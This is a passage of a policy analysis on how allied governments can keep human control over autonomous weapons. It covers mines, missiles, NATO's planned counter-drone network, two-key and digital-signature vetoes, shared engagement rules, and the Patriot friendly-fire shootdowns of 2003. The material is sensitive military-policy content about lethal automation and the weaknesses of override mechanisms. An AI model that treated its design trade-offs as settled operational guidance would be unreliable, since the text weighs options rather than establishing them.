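CNAS agrees with those who say that humans exercise control when they decide to activate a weapon. NSCAI, the U.S. government's commission on artificial intelligence, took a similar view and said that the human involvement needed depends partly on the time available.

The best example for this side is CAPTOR, a mine the American navy fielded in 1979. It sat anchored to the floor of the deep ocean, listened for Soviet submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one, without anyone approving the individual attack. But an officer approving each torpedo would have added little, because the mine did not attack surface ships, there was nothing civilian at that depth, and allied submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

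LOCAAS, a small American missile designed to hunt mobile missile launchers, had the same kinds of limits. It could fly about 110 km, search an area of 160 square kilometres, and attack only vehicles that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially if the search area grew or the mission lasted longer. CNAS presents this as evidence of American caution. The case also shows that limits on class, area and time may not be enough on land, where other vehicles may be in the same area.

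The opposing claim is that advance limits leave nobody to judge the actual target, which is literally true of both CAPTOR and LOCAAS. Paul Scharre made a related argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016), which assumes that militaries can sometimes use autonomous weapons lawfully and compares their risk with that of weapons that keep a human in the loop. He concluded that the risk was different in kind. He also thought that a person could often authorise targets without much delay, since the machine would still do the flying.

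The lack of human judgment matters more when the target could be mistaken for a civilian aircraft. A ballistic missile leaves very little time, but nothing civilian flies like one, so a well-tested limit on the class of target can replace most of a person's judgment. A single slow drone may look like a Cessna on radar, but it leaves minutes for a person to check. In both cases, A and B have less reason to disagree than their thresholds suggest.

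The hard cases are those in which the target's identity is in doubt and there is little time to decide. A cruise missile flies at about the speed of an airliner. Height and route usually distinguish them, but less reliably near an airport. Drones in a swarm are slow, but the operator has only 12 seconds for each one. In these cases, limits set in advance replace a judgement that someone would have wanted to make. C could reduce the danger by closing its airspace, or by allowing automatic fire only under weapons tight and only after B has shown that its software can tell cruise missiles from airliners.

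### A legal minimum of five seconds

In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, asked Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the requirement if the mission made it necessary, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

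ARI argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven seconds, after which more time adds less. It relies partly on a laboratory experiment on how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them. The result may not apply to air defence. Most adults know roads well, but an air defence operator looks at symbols on a screen and may have to decide whether the radar has made a mistake.

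The paper's own account of Patriot accidents in Iraq casts further doubt on the five-second minimum. According to that account, when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, an operator can't process and override the machine's recommendation, and the difference between automatic and manual mode becomes meaningless. ARI acknowledges that its minimum is conservative and that operators also need training, a suitable display and commanders who encourage them to question the machine.

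In the swarm example, operators with 12 seconds per drone would comfortably satisfy the rule, as would four operators facing 480 drones in ten minutes. A legal minimum based on how quickly a person can look at a screen could therefore make a very weak check seem adequate.

The exemption would probably also cover B's battery in automatic mode, because missile defence is the obvious example of a system that can't wait. The rule would have more effect on weapons such as loitering munitions that search for vehicles. Operators of those weapons often have more than five seconds anyway, unless the enemy has jammed the link, in which case the commander could use the waiver.

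The proposal also needs to specify what happens if the operator does nothing. ARI wants it to make human approval the norm. But a weapon that waits five seconds and then fires unless someone objects is still an autonomous weapon with a person on the loop. The law would have to require the operator's explicit approval as well as a pause.

Still, the proposal would make the commander who wanted to remove the human decision justify doing so and tell Congress. As written, it would require notice only to Congress, so an ally whose radar supplied the target might never hear of the change. Allies could adopt these requirements without the number, for instance by requiring B to notify A and C each time it switches its battery to automatic.

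### The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative

NATO is building a network in which these questions will arise on a large scale. The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative is a plan to connect thousands of sensors, drones and satellites along the alliance's borders with Russia and Belarus, from Finland to the Black Sea. It should have an initial capability against drones in 2027, according to *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (Adamowski, 2026).

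myportal.gr's *Το ΝΑΤΟ χτίζει αντι-drone τείχος από τη Φινλανδία μέχρι τη Μαύρη Θάλασσα*, a Greek summary of the same reporting, lists eight countries in the first phase: Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria. Engineers from 12 allies are learning to build national nodes for the network. In a test in Romania, five specialists connected three different sensors to the national control centre in about four days.

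*US Army, European allies weaving 'nation-to-nation kill web' on NATO's eastern flank* (Adamowski, 2026) quotes Major General Christopher Norrie describing the aim as "one kill web, nation-to-nation". A kill web lets many sensors pass targets to many weapons, instead of sending each report up and down a single chain. In *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around 'autonomous zone'* (Ruitenberg, 2026), Brigadier General Chris Gent of NATO's land command went further, describing a front-line zone where only uncrewed systems would operate at first, and sensors that would "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries". An effector is whatever acts on the target, such as a missile, an interceptor drone or a jammer.

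Gent acknowledged this A, B and C problem. He said one remaining hurdle is that NATO members give different permissions for autonomous sensors to fire effectors, but he did not describe a common rule to resolve it.

Other officers have offered reassurance that a human will decide on strikes. Major Ben Schiff of the U.S. Army manages the software that connects the network. In TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*, he says that humans decide what a drone does but need not fly it, because "we don't have a million pilots". 24 Chasa's *Новият отбранителен план на НАТО*, a Bulgarian account of the same interview, adds that he wants to automate the dullest part, when drones circle in search of targets, and bring in a person to decide what to strike. Brigadier General Thomas Löwin, also of NATO's land command, gave a similar assurance in a January 2026 interview. According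 to 24 Kanal's *Роботи і дрони замість піхоти*, a Ukrainian report on that interview, the plan includes machines that can open fire by themselves, but a human will decide on the use of lethal weapons.

These descriptions come from interviews with officers, not from rules that governments have adopted, and they allow different practices. A person could decide what a drone strikes by approving one tank, by approving a column of 20 vehicles, or by ordering the drone to attack any tank in a box for the next hour. A would accept the first and perhaps the second. The third makes the drone an autonomous weapon with limits set in advance. Schiff's remarks favour one of the first two, but he also points out there are too few people to fly all the drones. There may also be too few to approve every strike.

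The word "lethal" leaves another gap in Löwin's promise. An interceptor that destroys a drone normally kills nobody, so a government could keep the promise and still let machines shoot at drones without approval. Countering drones is the network's first planned job. The promise would then not cover cases where a machine mistakes a light aircraft for a drone.

The network could give people more or less time to decide. Major Matt Blubaugh, a U.S. Army spokesman, presents it as a way to give commanders more time, according to Antena 3's *NATO ridică o nouă „Cortină de Fier”, cu inteligență artificială*. Sensors near the border could do that by detecting drones farther from their targets. But the project also aims to cut the time between detecting a drone and destroying it. If a sensor gains two minutes, the allies can either let an officer use them to look at the track or fire two minutes earlier.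 A would have a strong case for letting the officer look if there were a single slow drone. If there were 200, B could reply that every early shot leaves fewer drones for the operators to deal with later.

### A wargame with autonomous weapons

There has been no war between two large autonomous forces, so researchers have used wargames to explore what one might look like. RAND, an American research institute, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Players represented governments in a future crisis in East Asia, with the United States and Japan on one side and China on the other. They had crewed and uncrewed forces and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems.

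Players used those choices to signal resolve and commitment, setting their systems to different levels of autonomy. The systems' speed then led to unintended escalation. The American and Japanese systems reportedly fired back after a North Korean missile launch, in a situation their players had not foreseen when they chose the settings. The advance permission worked as designed but produced a result that the players who gave it didn't want.

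RAND calls the study exploratory. A few people played one scenario, and the designers' rules determined how the machines would react. The escalation might not have happened with a different launch, different players or a setting that made the machines wait for approval. The game is useful to planners because it shows one way things could go wrong, but it can't show how likely that is. A later tabletop exercise, which Breaking Defense (2024) described, set large uncrewed American and Chinese forces against each other in a crisis near the Philippines. It used a different scenario, so it did not repeat RAND's game.

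The players' use of autonomy as a signal may matter more to a coalition than the escalation itself. Under NATO's command rules, the mode of B's battery is mainly up to B and the allied commander. If B switched it to automatic in a crisis to show that it was serious, Russia might think the whole alliance had decided to do so. A and C would then have good reason to want a say in when B switches modes, even if neither could have a say in whether the battery fires.

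## Can national limits be built into shared weapons and networks?

Engineers could give A and C a say over B's battery by building their limits into the equipment. A government that can't reach the crew in time could still rely on a lock, a boundary or a rule in the software. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, call this indirect control because it depends on trust in how the machine will perform. Under direct control, a person can step in, for example to override the machine.

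The best-known case of two allies sharing control of one weapon is a Cold War nuclear missile that relied on metal keys.

### Two keys for one missile

From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted 60 American Thor nuclear missiles. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) explains how the two governments shared control. The Royal Air Force operated the missiles, and American officers kept custody of the warheads. At launch, a British officer would turn a key to start the launch sequence and an American officer would turn another to arm the warhead. Their orders came through separate national channels.

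The keys gave each government a physical veto but did not settle how the prime minister and the president would reach a joint decision. Harold Macmillan and Dwight Eisenhower agreed on consultation procedures in the Murphy–Dean Agreement of June 1958, the subject of the historical study *A matter of joint decision*. The keys were also useful in domestic politics. During the Thor negotiations, the British government, under attack from the Labour opposition, asked for wording that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over missiles on American bases.

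The British veto was stronger than the American one. Only one American took part in each launch, so Twigge and Scott think it virtually inconceivable that the United States could have fired a Thor without the British crew. They are less willing to rule out a British crew arming one by itself. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers then had to correct the fault in all the missiles. Another officer recalled that finding ways round the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to identify weaknesses rather than exploit them. The Americans never fitted the Thors with Permissive Action Links, locks that require a code to arm a warhead.

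The need for speed weakened American control further. The two sides first planned to store the warheads away from the missiles, but getting a missile ready would then have taken 24 to 57 hours, compared with 15 minutes if its warhead was already fitted. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 it was decided to fit the warheads permanently. Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, was warned that "the only real control" left would be possession of one of the firing keys.

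The Thor missile's 15-minute countdown gave two governments just enough time to use a veto. The crew could pause it with eight minutes to go, when the missile was upright but unfuelled, or with two minutes to go, when it was fully fuelled. Each government also needed a working line to its own officer. Sir Kenneth Cross, who led Bomber Command during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, later said that he had kept trying to reach the Air Ministry and got no answer, but one of his senior staff officers remembered continuous contact.

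A pair of keys would work much less well for B's battery. A Thor would have fired once, at a target chosen long before, while a battery may have to fire dozens of times at objects that nobody had seen a minute earlier. If 200 drones arrived over ten minutes, two officers would each have to turn a key every three seconds. If each officer managed this in time for 90% of the shots, independently of the other, only 81% of the shots would go ahead. The worst mistake with a nuclear missile was to launch it without permission, so it was acceptable for a lock to sometimes block a permitted launch. In air defence, a blocked shot may let a missile through to a city.

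The officers could leave both keys turned all night, but that would be pre-delegation, and nobody would be judging each shot before turning a key. A second key might work better on the switch that puts B's battery into automatic mode. B would probably use that switch only a few times a week, often with some warning, and A could reasonably ask to hold the second key. A surprise attack would still be a problem if A's officer was asleep.

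### Signing for a shot

Over a network, digital signatures can do the same job as keys. *A Question no Data Standard can Answer*, a July 2026 Geopolitical Monitor article about coalitions in the Indo-Pacific, sets out a detailed design in which each state keeps a secret signing key in its own secure hardware, and a strike order becomes valid only when enough states have signed it. The allies would negotiate the number of signatures in advance. By default, one signature could release an interceptor against a confirmed incoming threat. An attack on a category of target the allies had already vetted might need signatures from a majority of states, and an attack on any other target might need signatures from all of them.

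Each state has a veto only if every state must sign. In the article's example, American, Japanese, Indian and Australian vessels patrol together, and any two of the four states can release an attack on a vetted target at sea, so an attack could go ahead even if Japan and India both refused. A separate ceiling, set by whichever of the four states accepts the least autonomy, would limit how far a machine could act by itself. In air defence, B could sign alone, so the signature would record B's consent without giving A or C any say.

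The scheme also works only if the launcher rejects unsigned orders. B owns the launcher and employs the people who maintain it, so A and C would have to inspect it or trust B. B would have to accept a weapon that might not fire if its allies' computers were down. Most governments would probably want a way to bypass the lock in an emergency, and their allies would then have to trust them not to use it.

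### Who may see, steer and launch

Coalition networks already restrict access by nationality and role. A file or radar track carries a label listing who may see it, and the network compares the label with the user's credentials. The same method could let only B's fire-control officers command B's launcher, while A's liaison officer could view the orders but not change them. This preserves national control over commands and information as long as the labels are right and nobody uses a colleague's account, but B keeps what it has learned from any track A has already sent.

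NATO's drone standard, STANAG 4586, lets one ally's ground station work with another ally's aircraft. It has five levels of control.

| Level | What the other ally's station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's data indirectly, through another station |
| 2 | Receive data directly from the drone |
| 3 | Also control the payload, such as a camera |
| 4 | Also fly the drone, except for launch and recovery |
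| 5 | Fly the drone, including launch and recovery |

B could give A level 2 so that A's analysts can watch the video while B keeps control of the drone. At level 4, A could fly the drone for an afternoon before B lands it. The levels describe technical control, and none corresponds to engagement authority. The payload can include weapons, so an ally that lends an armed drone at level 3 or above needs a separate agreement, and preferably a separate lock, to keep weapon release for itself. According to Geopolitical Monitor, the levels omit engagement authority because NATO developed such standards when a human operator always decided whether to fire, which kept the decision under national authority.

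The navies of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have shown in exercises that they can control one another's autonomous craft, according to *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026), also by Oktenli. In February 2026 the three countries tested about thirty autonomous capabilities off Australia's east coast and carried out a live strike with a one-way attack munition.

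### Stop messages

Air defence units exchange standard messages over tactical data links such as Link 16. A change of weapons control status affects what a battery may shoot at in general, while other orders apply to a single target. In American usage, "cease fire" means that the crew stops shooting at the target but keeps tracking it, and interceptors already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop shooting and destroy any interceptors in flight.

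A hold-fire message is the closest thing on the network to an override, but it works only if the link is up, the interceptor can destroy itself on command and the sender has authority over the battery. If C's controller realises that the target is a Cessna and sends a hold-fire message, B's crew may receive it and still have no duty to obey. B could agree beforehand to treat a hold-fire message from A or C as binding for 30 seconds unless B's own commander cancels it. That would give a host state a real override, though B might fear that a nervous ally would stop the battery from firing in the middle of a raid. Oktenli suggests in Global Security Review that allies adopt one tested procedure for halting any system in a combined force, whichever country it belongs to.

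Stopping a weapon increasingly requires a network. According to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), the old American directive on autonomous weapons exempted supervised defensive weapons from a special senior review only if people were beside them to shut them down by hand after a malfunction. The 2023 version extends the exemption to weapons that defend a base from another location through a network.

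### Boundaries and broken links

The 2023 directive also added a limit on area to the existing limit on time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can't field an autonomous weapon without limits on both. These limits suit a host state such as C, which can consent to automatic fire in one area for six hours. Software can also check position and time far more easily than a pilot's intentions.

The limit depends on accurate positions, which are harder to get where an enemy jams satellite navigation. Allies also need to agree on what must stay inside the box. An object flying at 800 km/h covers more than 2 km during an interceptor's ten-second flight, so it could be inside C's box when the battery fires and outside when the interceptor hits. If C is concerned about wreckage falling on a town, it should ask for a margin at the edge.

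Designers must also decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with the people who control it. It could hold fire, continue under its last permission for a few minutes, or switch to narrower limits. The 2012 American directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on drones from picking new targets after losing communications. Geopolitical Monitor would apply a similar principle to a whole coalition. If the network couldn't reach a member to confirm a shared action, the permission for that action would shrink at once. The allies would restore the full permission only after checking who was connected and authorising the action again.

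This protects the absent ally, but an enemy could then stop the battery from firing by jamming the link. If the battery kept firing without the link, the same jamming would prevent A and C from stopping it. B could reduce the problem by setting different behaviour for different targets, so that without a link the battery might still fire at ballistic missiles but not at slow drones.

### A log that nobody can quietly change

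Tamper-evident logs rely on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, an altered entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next one.

In Geopolitical Monitor's design, each ally keeps its own secret log but shares the relevant hashes whenever one state passes another a sensor track, an authorisation or an order to engage. Suppose state A's radar labelled an object "unknown" a few seconds before state B's battery fired. An agreed inspector could later confirm, without reading the rest of A's log, that A had recorded the entry before it sent the track and had not changed it since.

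The log preserves evidence of who sent what, which may matter in court, but it can't stop a weapon from firing. It depends on accurate clocks and on each state recording the event. If A's radar wrongly labelled an airliner "hostile", the hash would protect that label just as it would a correct one.

### Whose rule should the network follow?

These devices can enforce a rule, but the allies still have to choose one. Oktenli's proposal of August 2026 combines machine-readable thresholds with a most-restrictive rule, under which the strictest threshold applies. The shared system would also record which threshold it applied at the moment of action, and allies would rehearse cases of disagreement in coalition exercises.

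The three allies' declarations could be as short as "never" from A, "inside the approved area" from B and "only at an attacker" from C. The computer checks all three and lets the battery fire automatically only if all of them allow it. A's "never" therefore always prevents automatic fire, and the log records A's threshold as the reason for the wait.

If A left the network, B's and C's rules together would allow automatic fire at an attacker inside B's area, where B most needs speed. The most-restrictive rule therefore gives B a reason to disconnect A's radar, even though B's crew would then know less about the target. Oktenli would probably count A as a participant, because he lists the state whose sensors prompted the strike among those that might bear responsibility for it.

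The allies could choose another rule instead.

| Whose rule governs | Attacker inside B's area | Stray aircraft inside B's area | Attacker outside B's area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest of the three | A person approves | A person approves | A person approves |
| The firing state, B | Automatic | Automatic | A person approves |
| The host state, C | Automatic | A person approves | Automatic |
| The allied commander | The commander chooses | The commander chooses | A person approves, because of B's limits |

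The firing state's rule is the easiest to apply, since B already controls the launcher, but C would have to accept automatic fire at stray aircraft over its own towns. The host state's rule protects people on the ground. However, it also calls for automatic fire outside B's area, which B forbids, so C's rule could work only as an extra restriction on B's. The commander's rule gives the whole network one rule that can change with the threat, but an allied general could choose automatic fire and involve A in a shot that A would have refused. Oktenli worries most about that outcome, in which a cautious ally learns afterwards that it took part in a strike its own rules forbade.

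A better compromise might require permission from both B and C, because one owns the weapon and the other has people living below where it fires. A would control only its own contribution. It could label its tracks "not for automatic fire", and the battery would then have to use another radar or wait for a person. Under this arrangement, the battery could fire automatically only at attackers inside B's area. Unlike under Oktenli's rule, A would have no say over shots that don't use its data.

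The exercises would be useful whichever rule the allies chose. Organisers could send a simulated object along the edge of B's area and ask each country's officers, before they saw the log, whose threshold they thought applied. If the answers differed, the allies could correct the software or the officers' instructions before a real object arrived.

Oktenli's two articles don't resolve how much allies should reveal about their rules. In Global Security Review he suggests that allies publish standard profiles of their rules, but he also warns that adversaries will probe any visible differences. An enemy who read C's profile would know to send drones that circle without appearing to attack. Allies could exchange detailed profiles in secret and publish only outlines, but a patient enemy might still work out the details from how the allies' systems react.

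The American military has not settled this question either. In Air University's research topic *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, the U.S. Air Force asks for legal, policy and technical ways to coordinate several countries' rules of engagement without slowing their forces down.

### What the strictest rule costs

The most-restrictive rule blocks more types of engagement as more states join. Suppose three states each permit automatic fire for 80% of engagement types, and each state's refusals are independent of the others'. All three then permit 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the types. Under the same assumption, if each of NATO's 32 members permits 95%, all 32 permit 0.95 to the power of 32, or about 19%.

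Real refusals are unlikely to be independent. Few allies would object to automatic fire at a ballistic missile over the sea, but many would object to it near an airport. The three states would jointly permit 80% of types if they all refused exactly the same ones, and 40% if their refusals never overlapped. For the 32 states, the share could be anywhere from 95% to zero.

The percentages also count types of engagement, not shots, so a network limited to 19% of types might still handle most of the missiles in a real attack. Where the rule excludes automatic fire, a person can still approve the shot, but operators with 12 seconds for each drone may not have time to review them all.

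Combined national limits rule out much less if they include only those of the states taking part in a mission. Four states that each permit 95% would together permit 81%, again assuming independence. Geopolitical Monitor's ceiling works this way, and the system recalculates it when a member joins, a state changes its rules or a peacetime patrol turns into combat. An ally that contributes nothing to the mission then could not set the rule for everyone by declaring "never".

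However, the design ranks each country's permissions in tiers and uses the lowest tier as the limit. That doesn't work for B and C, because neither threshold is simply lower than the other. The software would have to compare their conditions one by one.

Computer scientists have long worked on such comparisons for access to information. XACML, an open standard for access policies first published in 2003, includes a "deny-overrides" method, in which one applicable refusal overrides any number of permissions. Oktenli's rule does the same for missiles. In the early 2000s the Coalition Agents Experiment, supported by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tested machine-readable policies on software belonging to notional coalition partners. A later American and British research programme, led by IBM from 2016, studied devices that write their own detailed policies within limits set by people,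 because coalitions change too quickly for staff to write every rule. That may be acceptable for deciding who can watch a drone's video, but a government would want to read a new rule for a weapon before it took effect.

### Writing the orders beforehand

A commander may need to specify much more than a declared threshold. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" that would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, and the missions it may carry out. It would also state the legal obligations, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for each function, and what the machine must record for later review.

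The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, experienced operators and simulation specialists. They would slow down a fast engagement in the simulator to examine each decision, then adjust the machine's limits and run the engagement again. In the field, the machine would compare what its sensors detect with the situations in the directive. If it lost contact with its commander, it would keep a record and send it when communications returned.

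The medical directives behind the idea are a discouraging model. Devitt cites ample evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and conversations with doctors rarely cover what eventually happens. Militaries face the same difficulty. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine to the functions people can plan for, and that the machine will keep following the agreement, though this consistency doesn't help once the facts have changed.

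In a coalition, the commander who signs a directive may lack information that other states hold. Devitt argues that commanders who receive only part of the relevant information can't take full moral responsibility for what they authorise. The directive for B's battery should therefore include A's error rates and C's civilian flight routes, and an officer from each state should update them.

Devitt leaves the exact contents to each state, but also suggests that a senior commander should understand the directive for every autonomous system under their command. An allied commander with batteries from five countries would have to learn five directives. A shared format would make these easier to compare, even if the allies kept different thresholds.

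### Turning law into measurements

C's rule permits automatic fire at an object that is "attacking", but a computer can't apply the rule until someone defines that word in measurable terms. C might define an attacker as anything that flies towards a defended site at more than 400 km/h, comes within 40 km and has no working transponder. That definition would miss a propeller drone carrying explosives, because it flies too slowly, and could include a business jet with a broken transponder on its way to an airport beside the site.

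C can adjust the numbers that define "self-defence" in its software, but B may use different ones. If the network compares only the term, it may report that B and C agree even though their software would fire at different aircraft. A useful profile has to include the numbers as well as the legal term.

Proportionality is even harder to encode, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. A government can set a maximum number of expected civilian deaths, and software can reject any strike above it. But a strike below the maximum may still be disproportionate if the target has little military value.

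A confidence score can mean different things on different systems. Devitt gives the example of software that reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck when the object is a cardboard cutout made to fool its sensor. The score measures how well the object fits the software's model. If one country trained its software on summer images and another on winter ones, a shared rule of "fire only above 95%" would not make the two systems equally reliable in snow.

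National limits have been easiest to encode where the legal judgement was simplest. Sari (2026) notes that autonomous defences have mainly faced missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. He expects better sensors and AI to widen the range of targets and settings. If so, limits that work for a ship defending itself at sea may be little evidence that allies can trust an autonomous system over a city.

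### Software from another country

Suppose B buys its battery's targeting software from an American company. B has declared that it will fire automatically only at "missiles and attack drones". An update then changes how the software recognises them. B's declared threshold stays the same, but the battery may now fire at objects it would have ignored the week before. A and C, which agreed to the old behaviour, may not know about the update.

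The American directive now requires a new senior review if changes to an autonomous weapon's algorithms, targets or operating conditions take it outside what officials originally approved. The Pentagon conducts that review, and B has no part in the decision. B needs the right to test and refuse updates, and enough engineers to use that right. If it refuses too many, its software may stop working with its allies' systems or fail to recognise a new Russian drone.

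F-35 operators have a similar dependence. In March 2025 some European politicians worried that the United States could switch off their fighters remotely, and the office that runs the programme denied that such a switch existed. But the aircraft need up-to-date data files to recognise threats, and most foreign operators rely on laboratories in the United States to produce them. A supplier could weaken an ally's air force by delaying those files.

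Targeting software can depend on several suppliers. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* reports that in the 2026 war with Iran the United States used Palantir's Maven system, running Anthropic's Claude, to help generate and prioritise targets. The article urges allies to agree which judgements should remain human before they fully integrate such systems, when they would have more bargaining power because they could still buy something else. The computers that run the software may also be abroad. RUSI's *Cloud Interoperability Between Allies During Crisis* reports that allied militaries increasingly rely on digital infrastructure outside their own borders.

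The same software with the same rules may behave differently on two allies' machines. Eurasia Review's *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, an October 2026 opinion piece, describes two systems that must each wait for a check before passing on a sensor track. One receives the answer in time, but the other is busy or overheating, misses the deadline and follows its fallback procedure. If the fallback is badly designed, the slower machine may have more freedom to act than the faster one. The example is hypothetical, but the remedy is sensible. A missing check should always narrow what the machine may do, and allies should run the same test cases on each country's actual hardware and repeat them after major changes.

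The allies could also have three teams write separate versions of the program that enforces their limits, and let the battery fire automatically only if all three versions allow it, but they can't count on the versions to fail independently. In a 1986 experiment that Eurasia Review cites, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input more often than chance would predict. Programmers working separately can find the same parts of a problem difficult and make mistakes there.

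An enemy could also attack any of these limits. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* identifies data, models and computing infrastructure as points of interference, and describes the weaknesses as similar in kind to existing cyber risks but potentially more serious in their effects. In a shared battery, an intruder who altered C's declared threshold could do as much harm as one who altered the radar picture. The allies therefore need to protect the declarations as carefully as the weapons, and keep a way to turn off automatic fire without relying on the same network.

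A's threshold depends less on this software than B's or C's does, because a person has to approve the shot. That person can disagree with the computer, but only if the screen shows more than the computer's conclusion.

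## Does a person with a veto stop wrong engagements?

Twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American soldiers operating Patriot missile batteries fired on a friendly aircraft that a computer had misidentified as a missile, although they could have overruled the computer. They destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq on 2 April, killing three airmen in total.

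A's demand for human approval is only worth the delay if the human refuses some of the wrong engagements.

### The Tornado

The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's own inquiry. The Tornado was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent a coded challenge to the object's IFF ("identification friend or foe") transponder and got no reply. They then fired in self-defence, which their rules of engagement allowed.

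Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered the IFF signal. The criteria were very broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a jet coming in to land could meet them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The crew had about a minute to decide, twelve times the five-second minimum that campaigners proposed to Congress in 2026. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have put their lives at risk if the symbol was right. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

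The crew also could not easily ask anyone else. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with another battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a British jet was returning.

Identification failed in both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The board concluded that the missing code made the accident more likely, though loading it would not have helped if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

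The coalition's procedures did not catch the error either. Planners had written the return routes without taking proper account of where the Patriot batteries were. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft with a broken IFF, but the Tornado's crew could have followed it only if they knew theirs was broken. Senior British officers served in the coalition's headquarters, but a British red card would not have helped, because the only British forces involved were the target.

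*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within procedures and without negligence. American officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it also blamed the rules. The board's finding is more useful to an ally, because a government that relies on human approval needs to know whether a crew can follow all its instructions and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

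### The F/A-18

More people had a chance to stop the second shot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the sequence using a summary from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war. One Patriot battery mistook Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and decided that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

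The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were watching the same hostile missile. They were all watching the same object, but they used the same kind of equipment and heard one another's conclusions, so the second and third opinions added little protection.

CENTCOM's summary did not explain why the radars showed a missile. Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* suggests that two similar radars in the same operating mode can create a false missile track when they follow the same aircraft. If he is right, the second battery may have helped cause the false track that it seemed to confirm. No official inquiry has publicly adopted his explanation.

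Soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but investigators released no details, so the public record doesn't show whether following the procedures would have saved White. False tracks had already appeared in Jordan, but units in Kuwait had not been told about them, according to an internal Army report cited in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004).

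### Why the crews believed the machine

After the war, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked researchers how such accidents had become almost inevitable in his branch. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that they found operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem, and crew training never covered it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

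Hawley diagnosed automation bias but did not blame the operators much. Over 25 years, engineers had moved more and more tasks to the computer, and the crew's job had changed from operating the weapon to supervising it. Nobody had worked out which decisions remained for the crew or whether people could reasonably make them.

Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. A crew could therefore have had good reason to doubt an alarm even if they knew the software was right about 99.99% of friendly flights.

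The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, and it recommended giving operators more control. The displays and training would also have to change, because a crew with more authority but no more information would be little better able to stop a wrong engagement than the crew that shot down the Tornado.

The two friendly aircraft accounted for 18% of the 11 engagements in which American units fired. This alarming figure is weak evidence of how good the crews were at refusing, because the sample is small and leaves out every false alarm that a crew recognised and ignored. If crews had correctly held fire on 50 occasions, for example, their record would look much better.

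### When somebody notices and nobody stops it

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the USS Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the first warning came from the strike group's lawyer, who saw friendly markings on a track that others had taken for an anti-ship cruise missile. A radio call to "stop shooting at us" followed.

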